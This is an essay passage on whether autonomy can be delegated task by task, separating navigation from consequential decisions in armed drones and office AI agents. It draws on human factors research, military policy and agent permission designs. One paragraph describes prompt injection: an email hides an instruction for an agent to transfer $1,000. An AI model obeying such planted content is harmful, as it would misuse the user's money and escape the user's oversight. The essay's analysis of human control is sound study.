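# Where to Draw the Line Between Autonomous Navigation and Consequential Decisions

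## What it means to let a machine steer while a person decides

Task-level delegation means dividing a job into tasks and deciding, for each one, whether a machine or a person does it. Armed forces use it for drones, and software companies use it for AI assistants. Usually the machine moves, searches and sorts, while a person makes the choices with serious or lasting effects, such as whether to fire a weapon, spend money or delete a record. This arrangement is older than modern AI. An autopilot, for example, holds a course while the captain decides whether to divert. But a single AI system can now do nearly every task in a job, including the ones the rules reserve for people.

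### A drone and an office assistant

Take an armed drone that works alongside crewed aircraft. It plans its route, avoids obstacles and searches an area with nobody steering it. When its sensors find something that might be a target, a person looks at the data and decides whether to strike.

The US Air Force is developing its Collaborative Combat Aircraft on roughly this plan. In July 2026 it announced that one of them, the YFQ-44A, had fired an air-to-air missile at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. According to the announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator". In it, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapon programmes, said the tests showed that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined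 parameters". Both statements can be true only if setting the parameters, or approving a shot inside them, counts as the decision.

An Australian test spread the work across more machines. Boeing (2025) announced that its uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone in December 2025. A crewed Super Hornet fighter identified and tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its own position, and an operator aboard a third aircraft, an E-7A radar plane, authorised the shot. Militarnyi's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Uses Guided Bomb Against Ground Target* (2026) reported the aircraft's first use of a bomb against a ground target.

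The office equivalent of the drone is a software agent, an AI system that plans and acts through software tools on a user's behalf. Suppose a user asks one to settle a supplier's account and tidy the invoice folder. The agent opens emails, reads the contract and matches invoices to deliveries without asking, but it must wait for approval before it sends money or deletes a file.

Commercial products work much like this. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for an agent that works through a user's files and apps, separates "read tools", which let the model look at content, from "write tools", which let it change something. The agent must get explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file, whatever mode the user has chosen. For purchases and messages, Anthropic advises users to switch to manual approval, so whether the agent stops to ask depends on a setting. In Google's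 *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent compares products and fills a shopping cart, then may hand the browser back to the user to finalise the payment. Google describes what the design "aims" to do and warns that its safeguards are not guaranteed to work.

### Autonomy, delegation and consequence

Autonomy is the ability of a machine to act without direct human intervention. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes it as a closed cycle in which sensors collect information from the surroundings, software processes it, and the machine acts on the result. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the ICRC sees no clear technical boundary between an "automated" system and an "autonomous" one.

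Autonomy also belongs to functions more than to whole machines. A landmine cannot move, so it has no autonomy in navigation, yet no person decides when it goes off or whom it kills. The drone in the running case has a great deal of autonomy in flight but none, on paper, in selecting and attacking targets, which the ICRC calls the critical functions. The ICRC calls this arrangement shared control. Under direct control, a person works every function, and under supervisory control, the machine does the whole task while a person watches and can step in. The argument for shared control is that people bring wider awareness and judgement, while machines bring speed and precision and do not tire.

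Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task means handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, so whoever delegates has to settle who answers for the result. A drone pilot who keeps the authority to fire has still handed over the authority to choose where the drone looks, perhaps without thinking of it as authority. The paper also notes that requests vary in grain. "Open this invoice and read me the total" is fine-grained, while "Settle the supplier's account" is coarse and leaves the agent to work out what the tasks are. Task-level delegation assumes that a person has divided the job into tasks, which is doubtful when the request is coarse.

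A consequential decision is a choice whose effects on people, property or money are serious or hard to undo. Software companies use similar criteria to classify actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an agent that uses a web browser, ranks actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. When the agent buys shoes, for example, searching for them and going to the checkout page are intermediate steps, while completing the purchase calls for a safeguard. Tomašev and colleagues class executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. The category can also depend on the setting. A missile strike can't be undone, but deleting a file matters little if a backup exists and a great deal if none does.

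### Systems that advise and systems that do everything

A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends but does not apply force. Software that marks a vehicle on a drone's video feed as a probable missile launcher is decision support if a person then decides what to do about it. A system that only advises can be close to one that acts on its own. The ICRC described border "sentry" weapons that identified and selected human targets by themselves and needed an operator only to verify the target and authorise fire. It also warned that a software upgrade alone might turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

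In an integrated system, one model or several closely linked models perform several tasks with no fixed handover from one to the next. Older machines had handovers built in. If one program flies the aircraft, another recognises vehicles and a third controls the weapon, an engineer can test each alone and put a switch between any two. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, cites the expectation, in a 2024 US national security memorandum, that many such "bespoke tools" would give way to "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability". DiNapoli asks what happens to the human's role when an uncrewed aircraft no longer just flies from one point to another but adapts to whatever it meets.

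Software agents have already begun to combine steering with deciding. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a single model that does multi-step research, operates a browser, runs code and draws on the user's connected accounts. The same model can read invoices and fill in the payment form. A person can still be asked to approve the payment, but there is no longer an obvious point at which to hand over control between reading the invoices and building the case for paying them.

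### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases are commonly used to describe human control over a machine. A person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot act without that person's command, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can override it. "Out of the loop" means that the machine acts with no human involvement. For the office agent, these correspond to approving each payment, watching a task run with a stop button at hand, and leaving a scheduled task to run overnight. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian drones can already operate out of the loop, finding, selecting and striking targets without an operator.

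The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are useful, but which one applies depends on what counts as the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the loop is driving as a whole, the driver is in it, steering and switching the system on and off. If the loop is only the control of speed and distance, the same driver doing the same things is on it. Likewise, in the drone example, the pilot is in the loop for the single missile shot but at best on the loop for the search flight. One US Air Force secretary compared the pilot of the crewed aircraft to someone "calling plays" for the drones. DiNapoli notes that a former NATO secretary general regarded a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

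DiNapoli also complains that the phrases set no standard for what the person does. Someone who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on counts as being in the loop, just like someone who weighs the evidence.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also wants to drop the loop vocabulary, for nearly the opposite reason. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator), and argues that loop language implies a continuous supervision that ordinary guided missiles never had. Horowitz prefers "human judgment", which means an informed human decision before the use of force. A commander who authorises a whole mission can supply it. DiNapoli argues for a different standard, "meaningful human control", which Horowitz says the US government has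 consistently opposed as unrealistic. The two would therefore put the human decision in different places. Horowitz also warns that senior officials sometimes speak of a human-in-the-loop requirement that the written policy does not contain. An assurance about one aircraft programme is therefore weaker than a rule that binds all of them.

### The claim, and a yardstick for it

The claim under test is that people can grant autonomy task by task, and can therefore draw a safe line between navigation functions (moving, routing, searching, avoiding obstacles) and consequential decisions. For a software agent, navigation means finding and reading information. The claim gained considerable support in 2019, when the ICRC concluded that the most effective answer to the unpredictability of autonomous targeting is to keep the critical functions under direct human control, while other functions may be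 autonomous. Dividing tasks this way also has practical appeal, because it reserves scarce human attention for the choices where mistakes do the most harm, and a named person makes those choices. The question has some urgency because President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine has warned that AI may be taking the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027, as Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

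Drawing a line is easy, and the harder matter is whether it holds. The yardstick below is home-made and comes from no treaty, directive or product manual. A line between delegated tasks and a reserved decision holds if:

1. the delegated tasks do not in effect settle the reserved decision;
2. the person deciding has the information, time and independence to decide otherwise; and
3. the system keeps to its side in situations nobody foresaw.

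Condition 1 cannot require that navigation have no influence on the decision. A drone that searches the north of a town will find different vehicles from one that searches the south, and any decision depends on what was found. The machine has settled the decision when its output is enough to predict the person's answer, whatever the facts are. If the drone sends one cropped image with one label and the pilot approves whatever arrives, the search has determined the target. If an agent reports that thirty invoices are duplicates and the user clicks "delete" without opening any of them, the click adds little. A high approval rate does not prove that the machine settled the decision, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything from a machine that is nearly always right, so the better evidence is how the person responds when the machine is wrong.

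Condition 2 builds on the ICRC's minimum for anyone supervising an autonomous system: continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so. Even a person who formally approves targets may have too little time to intervene. DiNapoli describes a US Army gun system, C-RAM, whose operator certifies incoming rockets and mortar rounds as targets in a window so short that some critics regard the human as out of the loop. Condition 2 adds independence, meaning that the person has some basis for judgement besides the machine's own account and can refuse without being penalised. This addition is consistent with the ICRC's warnings about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and about a "moral buffer", where the operator shifts responsibility onto the machine.

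Condition 3 concerns the machine. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently a system works without failing, from predictability, which is how well one can say what it will do in a particular circumstance. A landmine may be reliable, detonating every time something heavy enough presses on it, but nobody can predict who will step there. DiNapoli offers a harder case, in which the drone leaves its assigned mission to deal with a sudden threat to the crewed aircraft. It is unclear whether that counts as navigation. For the agent, the standard example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to transfer $1,000. The danger comes from reading, a task that looked harmless enough to delegate. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that, once a user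 approves a plan, the agent "will not deviate from the stated plan" without permission. The question under Condition 3 is whether such promises hold when the agent reads web pages and emails that its makers never imagined.

The conditions can fail separately. A lock that holds the missile on its rail until a person presses a button does much to keep the machine within its role. But the search can still choose the target, and the lock gives the person neither more time to decide nor a second source of information.

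Different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions. Human factors theory, the study of how people work with machines, can explain why a delegated search might settle a decision or why a supervisor might stop checking, but not how often either happens with a given system. Military doctrine and law show where states have drawn the line and whom they hold responsible, but not whether operators follow the rules. The design of a permission system shows which actions the software can block, which is strong evidence on condition 3 for the actions its designers listed and weak evidence for the rest. It does not show whether users read what they approve. Controlled experiments are the best way to test condition 2, because a researcher can plant a wrong recommendation and count who catches it. However, participants usually know that nobody will die or go bankrupt, and results from one task may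 not apply to another. Records of systems in use cover unforeseen situations with real stakes, but secrecy and selective reporting leave them incomplete, accidents attract more attention than uneventful days, and there is seldom a comparison group to show what people would have done without the machine.

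## How human factors research divides work between people and machines

For more than seventy years, human factors researchers have studied which work to give to people and which to machines. They began by comparing the abilities of the two. By the late 1970s they were asking how much of a decision a machine should take over, and by 2000 they were asking which part of a task it should do and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The consequences matter most for the drone, because they are a reason to have a person fire the missile even when the machine could.

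### Fitts's list

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board funded a group of psychologists to plan research on the people in future air traffic control systems. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). It concluded that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at applying force quickly and precisely, doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

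Measurements supported some entries. Pilots who had to level an aircraft by instruments after wearing a blindfold took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot reacts much faster. The group admitted that other entries were "little better than informed opinions".

Engineers came to read the list as a rule that each function should go to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review that found the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for dividing work between the two. For the drone, the rule assigns the flying to the machine and the judgement about the target to the pilot.

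Fitts's list leaves the decision to fire with the pilot only while the pilot is the better judge of targets. Fitts and his co-authors compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Each time machines improve at recognising patterns or recalling facts, an entry moves from the human column to the machine column, and the work that went with it moves too. Under this rule, a machine that judged targets better than pilots would decide whether to fire. The list contains no separate reason for a person to make the grave decisions.

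A less famous passage in the same report bears more directly on human control. In it, Fitts and colleagues sketched four possibilities for the controller of the future. The controller might disappear altogether, watch an automatic system and take over when it failed, perform only the critical functions while machinery did the rest, or stay in charge with better displays and computers. The third possibility, in which the controller performs only the critical functions, is the same as task-level delegation.

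The psychologists were most doubtful about having people monitor machines. People who have little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Someone who takes over in an emergency also needs to have understood the traffic for some time beforehand. The group proposed the reverse, with machines monitoring people and stopping them from making dangerous mistakes. Railways already worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mainly automatic equipment preventing collisions. The equivalent on a drone would be software that blocks any shot into a protected area, even if the pilot orders it. A person could still make the decision to fire, but the software would be the last safeguard, a role that most assurances about armed drones give to a person.

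### Ten levels between manual and automatic

Fitts's list assigns each function to either a person or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed something in between for undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, which an operator controls from a distance. Murky water and signal delays made direct control clumsy, and the robots of the time could not do the work alone because many undersea jobs are different each time.

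The compromise was supervisory control over short stretches of work. In one system from the same laboratory at MIT, an operator could program an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut, pulled on it, and measured the resistance. High resistance meant the nut was still attached, so the arm turned it again. The operator started the job and could take over at any time, but made none of the small decisions along the way.

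Sheridan and Verplank set out the possible ways to divide work between people and machines as a scale of ten levels. Their table filled three pages, and most later writers print a condensed version. The wording varies. PetroWiki, an online reference for petroleum engineers, has a revised scale, for example. The logic is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
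| 1 | Gives no help with the choice | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Sets out the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a short list | Chooses from the list and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a delay | Can veto it before time runs out |
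| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to think of asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports when its own rules call for it | Learns only what those rules let through |
| 10 | Acts without reference to anyone | Nothing |

The largest step is from level 5, where the computer waits for the person's approval, to level 6, where it acts unless the person objects in time. Suppose the office agent prepares a supplier's payment late on Friday, after the user has gone home. The payment would wait until Monday at level 5, but at level 6, with an hour allowed for a veto, it would go out that evening. From level 7 upwards, the computer always acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ only in what it tells them afterwards.

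The scale leaves out how the computer arrived at its options. A pilot who picks one vehicle from a list of three is at level 3 whether the software searched a whole town or a single street. The scale also does not mark any level as the right one. Sheridan later wrote that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) restricts the ten levels to selecting decisions and actions. It treats gathering and integrating information as a separate dimension of automation, and carrying out the action as another.

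Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the information dimension in two, giving four stages that roughly follow how a person senses something, makes sense of it, decides and responds. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The first stage is information acquisition. At a low level of automation, a machine points a sensor where an operator directs or sweeps it in a fixed pattern. At a middle level, it sorts or highlights incoming data but leaves everything visible. At a high level, it filters the data, and the person sees only what remains.

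Information analysis comes next. A simple version projects a vehicle's track a few minutes ahead. A more complex one combines many readings into a single value, such as the probability that the vehicle is a missile launcher.

The ten levels apply largely unchanged to the third stage, decision and action selection. The fourth stage, action implementation, covers how much of the physical or digital work of carrying out the choice is done by the machine. Automation at this stage is low when a user types every field of a bank transfer, and high when the user presses a key and lets the agent fill in the form.

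Two systems can therefore look alike from outside because a human gives the order to fire in both, even though they divide the rest of the work very differently. Parasuraman and colleagues described THAAD, a US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, as highly automated in gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but not in carrying out the action, which a person controlled. In another system, a person might examine the raw data and make the decision, then leave the machine to carry it out.

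### How the design procedure works

A designer using the model first chooses which stages to automate and a provisional level for each, then tests those choices, starting with their effect on the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues put this test first because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity." A pilot who stops flying the drone starts supervising it, which is a different job with its own kinds of error.

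They ask about four effects in particular:

- **Workload.** Good automation reduces it. Automation that is awkward to set up or interpret can add work, often when the operator is already busy.
- **Situation awareness**, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People tend to notice changes less when someone or something else makes them.
- **Complacency.** An operator who has seen a machine succeed many times may stop checking it, especially with other tasks to do, and so miss the occasional failure.
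- **Loss of skill.** People get worse at decisions they no longer make, which matters on the day they have to make one.

If the provisional levels do badly on these, the designer changes them and repeats the test. Only then come the secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and what a wrong outcome would cost. These two combine into a simple measure of risk:

risk = probability of a wrong outcome × cost of that outcome

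Suppose the office agent and the drone each make one mistake in a hundred. An invoice put in the wrong folder takes a few minutes to fix, but a mistaken strike may kill the passengers of a civilian lorry. The procedure therefore supports full automation for the filing but not for the strike, even though the two machines are equally reliable. Weighing the consequences of mistakes is the main advance on Fitts's list, which assigned a task to a machine if it outperformed a person.

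For high-risk choices, Parasuraman and colleagues would allow a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, provided the automation is reliable, but much less in making the decision. The National Research Council panel, which Wickens chaired, advised that where uncertainty and risk are high, automation of the decision should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4.

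The reasoning is that a person who has to decide from displayed information is still working on the problem, so when the machine is wrong, they have some chance of noticing that a label does not fit the picture. If the machine has already decided, the person has less reason to look, less practice at deciding and perhaps only a few seconds to object.

The exception is a danger that leaves no time for a person to respond. A nuclear reactor shuts itself down when it detects certain faults, because waiting for an operator would be worse than an occasional needless shutdown. Incoming rockets leave similarly little time for the Army's C-RAM gun to respond.

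Experimental support for the reasoning about operators is mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) automated different parts of a simulated control task and sometimes made the automation fail. Automating the implementation helped performance most while everything worked, but it left people worse at recovering from a failure, which fits the worry about taking people out of the task. However, when the computer selected the option, operators had a lower workload and *better* awareness of the situation. The case for keeping high-risk decisions with people is therefore stronger when based on the consequences of errors and the difficulty of recovery than on a general claim that automated decisions reduce awareness.

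### The drone, stage by stage

The procedure gives roughly this profile for the drone's search for a missile launcher. The ratings are illustrative, and another designer could defend different ones.

| Stage | What the drone does | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Plans its search, aims its cameras and highlights vehicles, but keeps the full video available | High, short of filtering | Constant steering would exhaust the pilot, and a filter could hide a mistake |
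| Information analysis | Labels likely launchers, and shows its confidence and the image behind each label | Moderate | Labels save time, but the pilot needs a way to check them |
| Decision selection | Presents candidates and may recommend one | 3 or 4 | A wrong strike kills people and nobody can reverse it |
| Action implementation | Times the release and guides the missile after the pilot's order | High | The machine is faster and steadier, and the pilot has already made the choice |

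Flying is a separate task with its own four stages, in which the drone senses terrain, works out where it is, picks a route and moves its control surfaces. All four can be highly automated, since a poor route usually wastes only fuel and time.

The panel's ceiling of level 4 for decisions rules out a drone that picks a target, prepares the shot and asks the pilot to press "approve", because that is level 5. At level 4, the pilot would have to compose the order, at least by designating the target. This makes the pilot look at the target, though the extra effort may seem pointless when the drone's recommendation is right.

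The Air Force's YFQ-44A is harder to place on the ten-level scale. The aircraft is at level 5 if the pilot approves each shot, but at level 7 or above for each shot if it may fire at anything that meets the pilot's parameters. To use the scale, a designer must at least decide which of these arrangements applies.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment close to this case. Pilots flew a simulated task manually, with full automation, or with partial automation in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the study favours leaving the final release to the pilot. This is good evidence that keeping the release decision helps a pilot stay attentive. But the purpose of reserving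 that decision is to let the pilot refuse to fire when the computer has identified the wrong target, and neither monitoring speed nor tracking error, which the study also measured, shows whether a pilot would do so.

### Why its defenders keep the model

Before the drone flies, its designers must decide which controls the pilot gets, what appears on the screen and what happens if the pilot does not answer. An engineer who rejects every scheme for allocating functions still allocates them, but without stating the reasons. Defenders of the stages-and-levels model see it as a way to make those choices openly and to predict roughly the drawbacks of each.

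De Winter and Dodou concede that Fitts's list is rough and ignores motivation, fatigue, training and the organisation around the operator, as well as tasks that people and machines do equally well. But they argue that a theory is useful because it leaves things out. More exact models tend to apply to fewer situations. One model they discuss estimates a driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, then sets how long the car delays its messages. It is precise, but it doesn't address who should choose a target, and it may not hold outside a laboratory.

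De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains how engineers have already divided work, but they say that on this view it is not a guide to engineering decisions. The list could therefore correctly explain why autopilots exist without helping anyone decide whether the next drone should select its own targets.

Wickens makes a stronger case by offering a prediction that designers can use. In a 2017 retrospective, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens defended the model as a coarse guide to trade-offs. Raising the level of automation at any stage, or extending it to a later stage, increases what Wickens calls the degree of automation. A higher degree brings more benefit while the machine works and more trouble when it fails. Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

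For the drone, the prediction means that every improvement that lets the pilot relax also makes the rare failure more dangerous, so a designer should not judge the system only by how it performs on ordinary days. The trade-off does not have to be fixed, however. The remedy proposed in lecture slides hosted by NASA is to make the automation transparent, so that operators can see what it is doing and stay aware of the situation. Showing the pilot the image behind each label is a small example.

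Critics doubt that levels of automation describe real work well, and Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that models built on human information processing may not fit operators in complex systems. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that their critics had not properly tested the trade-off, which is based on a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. Even if the critics are right about complex systems, a designer would still need a way to choose between level 4 and level 6, and in any setting, a system that waits for a person's approval differs from one that acts unless a person objects.

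### The assumption that stages can be set separately

The procedure depends on the assumption that a designer can set the level of automation at one stage without changing what the levels at the other stages mean. Parasuraman and colleagues allow a system to have all four types of automation at different levels. The recommendation for high-risk choices also depends on the decision staying as open as it was before when gathering and analysing information are highly automated.

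Suppose forty vehicles are in the search area. The drone filters out thirty-seven and shows the pilot three, and the pilot chooses one. The decision stage is at level 3, well below the ceiling. But the software has already ruled out the other thirty-seven, and if the real launcher is among them, the pilot cannot choose it. If the drone had shown all forty and highlighted the same three, the pilot could have chosen one of the others. The decision stage could have the same rating in both designs, although the pilot has much less to decide in the first.

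Drawing boundaries between tasks is also difficult. Choosing where to fly is part of navigation, but it also begins information acquisition for targeting. A designer who assesses navigation alone will conclude that errors in that choice have minor consequences and automate it fully, missing the consequences that appear later in targeting.

The procedure offers some protection because its first test is the effect on the operator. A designer who tries the whole profile with real pilots may find that they understand too little about the rejected vehicles, and can then loosen the filter. But an integrated system may have no separate filter to loosen, if a single model searches for vehicles and assesses them as targets in the same computation.

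## The case that tasks cannot be separated

Deciding separately how much to automate each stage makes sense only if changing one task leaves the others unchanged. Several critics deny that it does, but their objections differ. Some reject numbered levels of automation but would still divide the work between people and machines, so their objection does not threaten the line between steering and deciding. Others doubt that anyone can treat the tasks as separate at all, and if they are right, that line is hard to defend.

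### The Defense Science Board's advice

The best-known criticism of "levels of autonomy" appears in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board's task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of the concept and told the Pentagon to abandon it.

The task force complained that a single autonomy rating for a drone, or for its whole mission, is misleading because a drone does many things at once. It may hold its course unaided and suggest where to point its camera, yet wait for an order before it fires, which puts it at three levels at the same time. The task force also thought that the levels had led developers to focus on the computer rather than on what the computer and its operator could do together. Developers added functions, and the resulting systems coped badly with surprises and needed extra staff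 to fill the gaps.

Instead of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed looking at every design in three ways. The designer first asks whether the operator of one vehicle, the leader of a team of vehicles, or the mission commander needs each function. The designer then follows the mission from start to finish, because a function suited to a computer during a routine flight may need a person when the plan changes. Finally, the designer examines five trade-offs, including one between efficiency and thoroughness. For example, a planner that saves computation by relying on expectations may keep following a plan after the situation has changed. Another trade-off is between close detail and the wider picture. The Predator drone collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

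These criticisms do not rule out delegating individual tasks. One stated purpose of the framework is "the explicit allocation of cognitive functions and responsibilities" between human and computer, and the task force wanted more delegation of work such as landing and route planning. Defenders of levels can also accept much of the criticism. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists guidance, object recognition and targeting as separate functions and allows the level for a given task to change over time, which answers the complaint about giving a whole mission one number.

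In a less quoted passage, the task force objected on practical grounds to treating the autonomy of the vehicle separately from the autonomy of the mission. The same programming methods serve both, and keeping them apart had produced duplicated work and incompatible software. The task force also described how, if the two were joined, the aircraft could hover, stare or circle in response to what its mission sensors picked up. A soldier could ask a small drone to find a class of object in some area, and software would work out the flight path from the terrain and the camera's field of view. The flight path is then part of the search, so anyone who writes a rule that delegates flying and reserves targeting has to decide whether such a path counts as flying or targeting.

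### How automating one task changes another

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2011) argues that levels of autonomy are an insufficient basis for designing human-machine teams because they leave out interdependence. Slides from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC, 2017) define interdependence as the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity, and list three requirements for supporting it: observability, predictability and directability.

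Suppose a pilot searches a town by flying a drone by hand. By the time a possible missile launcher appears, the pilot knows that the camera passed a lorry depot two streets back and that trees hid half of the next road. If the search is automated, the approval step stays the same, but approving a strike becomes harder because the pilot no longer has the knowledge that came from flying.

A designer can restore some of what the pilot lost. The drone could show the streets it has covered, search in a pattern the pilot can predict, and accept an order to return to the depot. These features correspond to IHMC's three requirements, and a designer who only sets the level for each task could easily leave out all three.

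Defenders can fairly reply that the procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues already tests the effect on the operator first, so the disagreement is partly about where to begin. Johnson and colleagues would begin with the links between the tasks, while designers using the older procedure begin with the tasks and find the links during testing. Even Johnson and colleagues' method, "co-active design", has designers analyse interdependence to work out what they should automate. Interdependence is therefore a good reason not to design or test navigation alone, but it doesn't show that a person cannot keep the decision to fire.

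### Evidence from realistic simulators

In 2018 David Kaber, who had run experiments on levels of automation with Endsley, opened a journal debate about whether the levels were worth keeping. His article noted the criticism that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber wanted to repair the framework. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) proposes describing in more detail how people respond at each level, in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. Sheridan, whose ten levels had started the tradition, was less hopeful and replied that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

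Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, would abandon the repair. They re-examined the 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect, the prediction that more automation improves performance in routine work but worsens it when the automation fails. Only four of the experiments had used participants other than students. In those four, the trade-off mostly disappeared, and among air traffic controllers the degree of automation had no relation to any of the six measures of performance, workload and situation awareness.

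Jamieson and Skraaning's most direct evidence on separability comes from a nuclear plant simulator. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reanalysed a 1998 study in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from the simulator's records. They measured how often and for how long the automatic devices acted, and how much work the operators did by hand, then combined the figures in several ways. No formula reproduced the experts' classification, and Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any other classification by choosing among formulas. They concluded that the level of automation and the work itself "seem inseparable in real life".

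That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to regulate by level, but it is weaker evidence against reserving one particular action for a person. The original researchers deliberately let the level vary with the scenario, which makes the results hard to interpret, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged. An engineer can also require a person to open a particular valve in a power plant without being able to rate the plant's overall automation.

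A later experiment put licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator and varied how much automation helped them carry out procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that the crews' situation awareness rose with automation, and that the expected harm to performance during failures did not appear. Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure was in the plant, where a valve stuck, while the software helping the crew kept working. For the drone, this is like testing a pilot's response to engine trouble when the worry is a wrong target label. Wickens and colleagues also noted that the operators' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

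The objection is sound here, because a person's veto over a strike matters most when the machine's advice is wrong, and the experiment did not include that situation. But the doubts about levels of automation also weaken a common argument made by critics. If the degree of automation predicts little in complex work, we cannot assume that the pilot of a highly automated drone has lost track of events.

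Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written policies based on ranked levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots were combining the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that fitted no single ranking. This is evidence against ranked levels, but it tends to support task-level delegation, since the pilots were deciding function by function what to hand over.

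The usual remedy is to show operators more of what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that this helped when automation controlled individual components, but not when it took over the steps of a procedure. Capable agents also take over whole sequences of steps, so designers should test displays that show more of what these agents are doing before relying on such displays.

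### More automation without less control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the ten levels' assumption that more automation always means less human control. He treats automation and control as separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, is highly automated but leaves the photographer in charge. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the photographer previews the picture, can touch the screen to move the focus, and decides when to shoot.

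Shneiderman also rejects the idea that computers are "co-active partners", which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues. He thinks computers should support people's work and leave responsibility clearly with people. Both camps still ask designers for similar things, including clear displays of what the machine is doing and ways to redirect it.

Separating control from automation helps defenders of delegation, because automatic navigation does not necessarily weaken the pilot's control. But it also means that a manual firing button does not guarantee a high degree of control. If a camera automatically selected the position, framed the scene and offered one picture for approval, the photographer would still press the button but would have little control over the photograph.

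Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to be done. Until they exist, a manufacturer can claim that an arrangement is high in both, and critics have no agreed way to check.

### One model that recognises and flies

The objections so far apply to machines built from separate parts. Drone researchers are now building systems in which one learned model does both the recognising and the flying. These systems, called vision-language-action models, turn camera images and a written instruction into movement.

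*CosFly-VLA* (2026), from the drone maker Autel Robotics and four universities, describes one for following a moving target, such as a pedestrian, through a city. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The model receives the last five camera frames, a description of the target, and a record of where the drone and the target have been.
2. A shared network, adapted from a general vision-language model, combines all this into one internal representation.
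3. Three small output networks read from that representation. One estimates whether the target is visible, one draws a box around it, and one plans the next eight movements.
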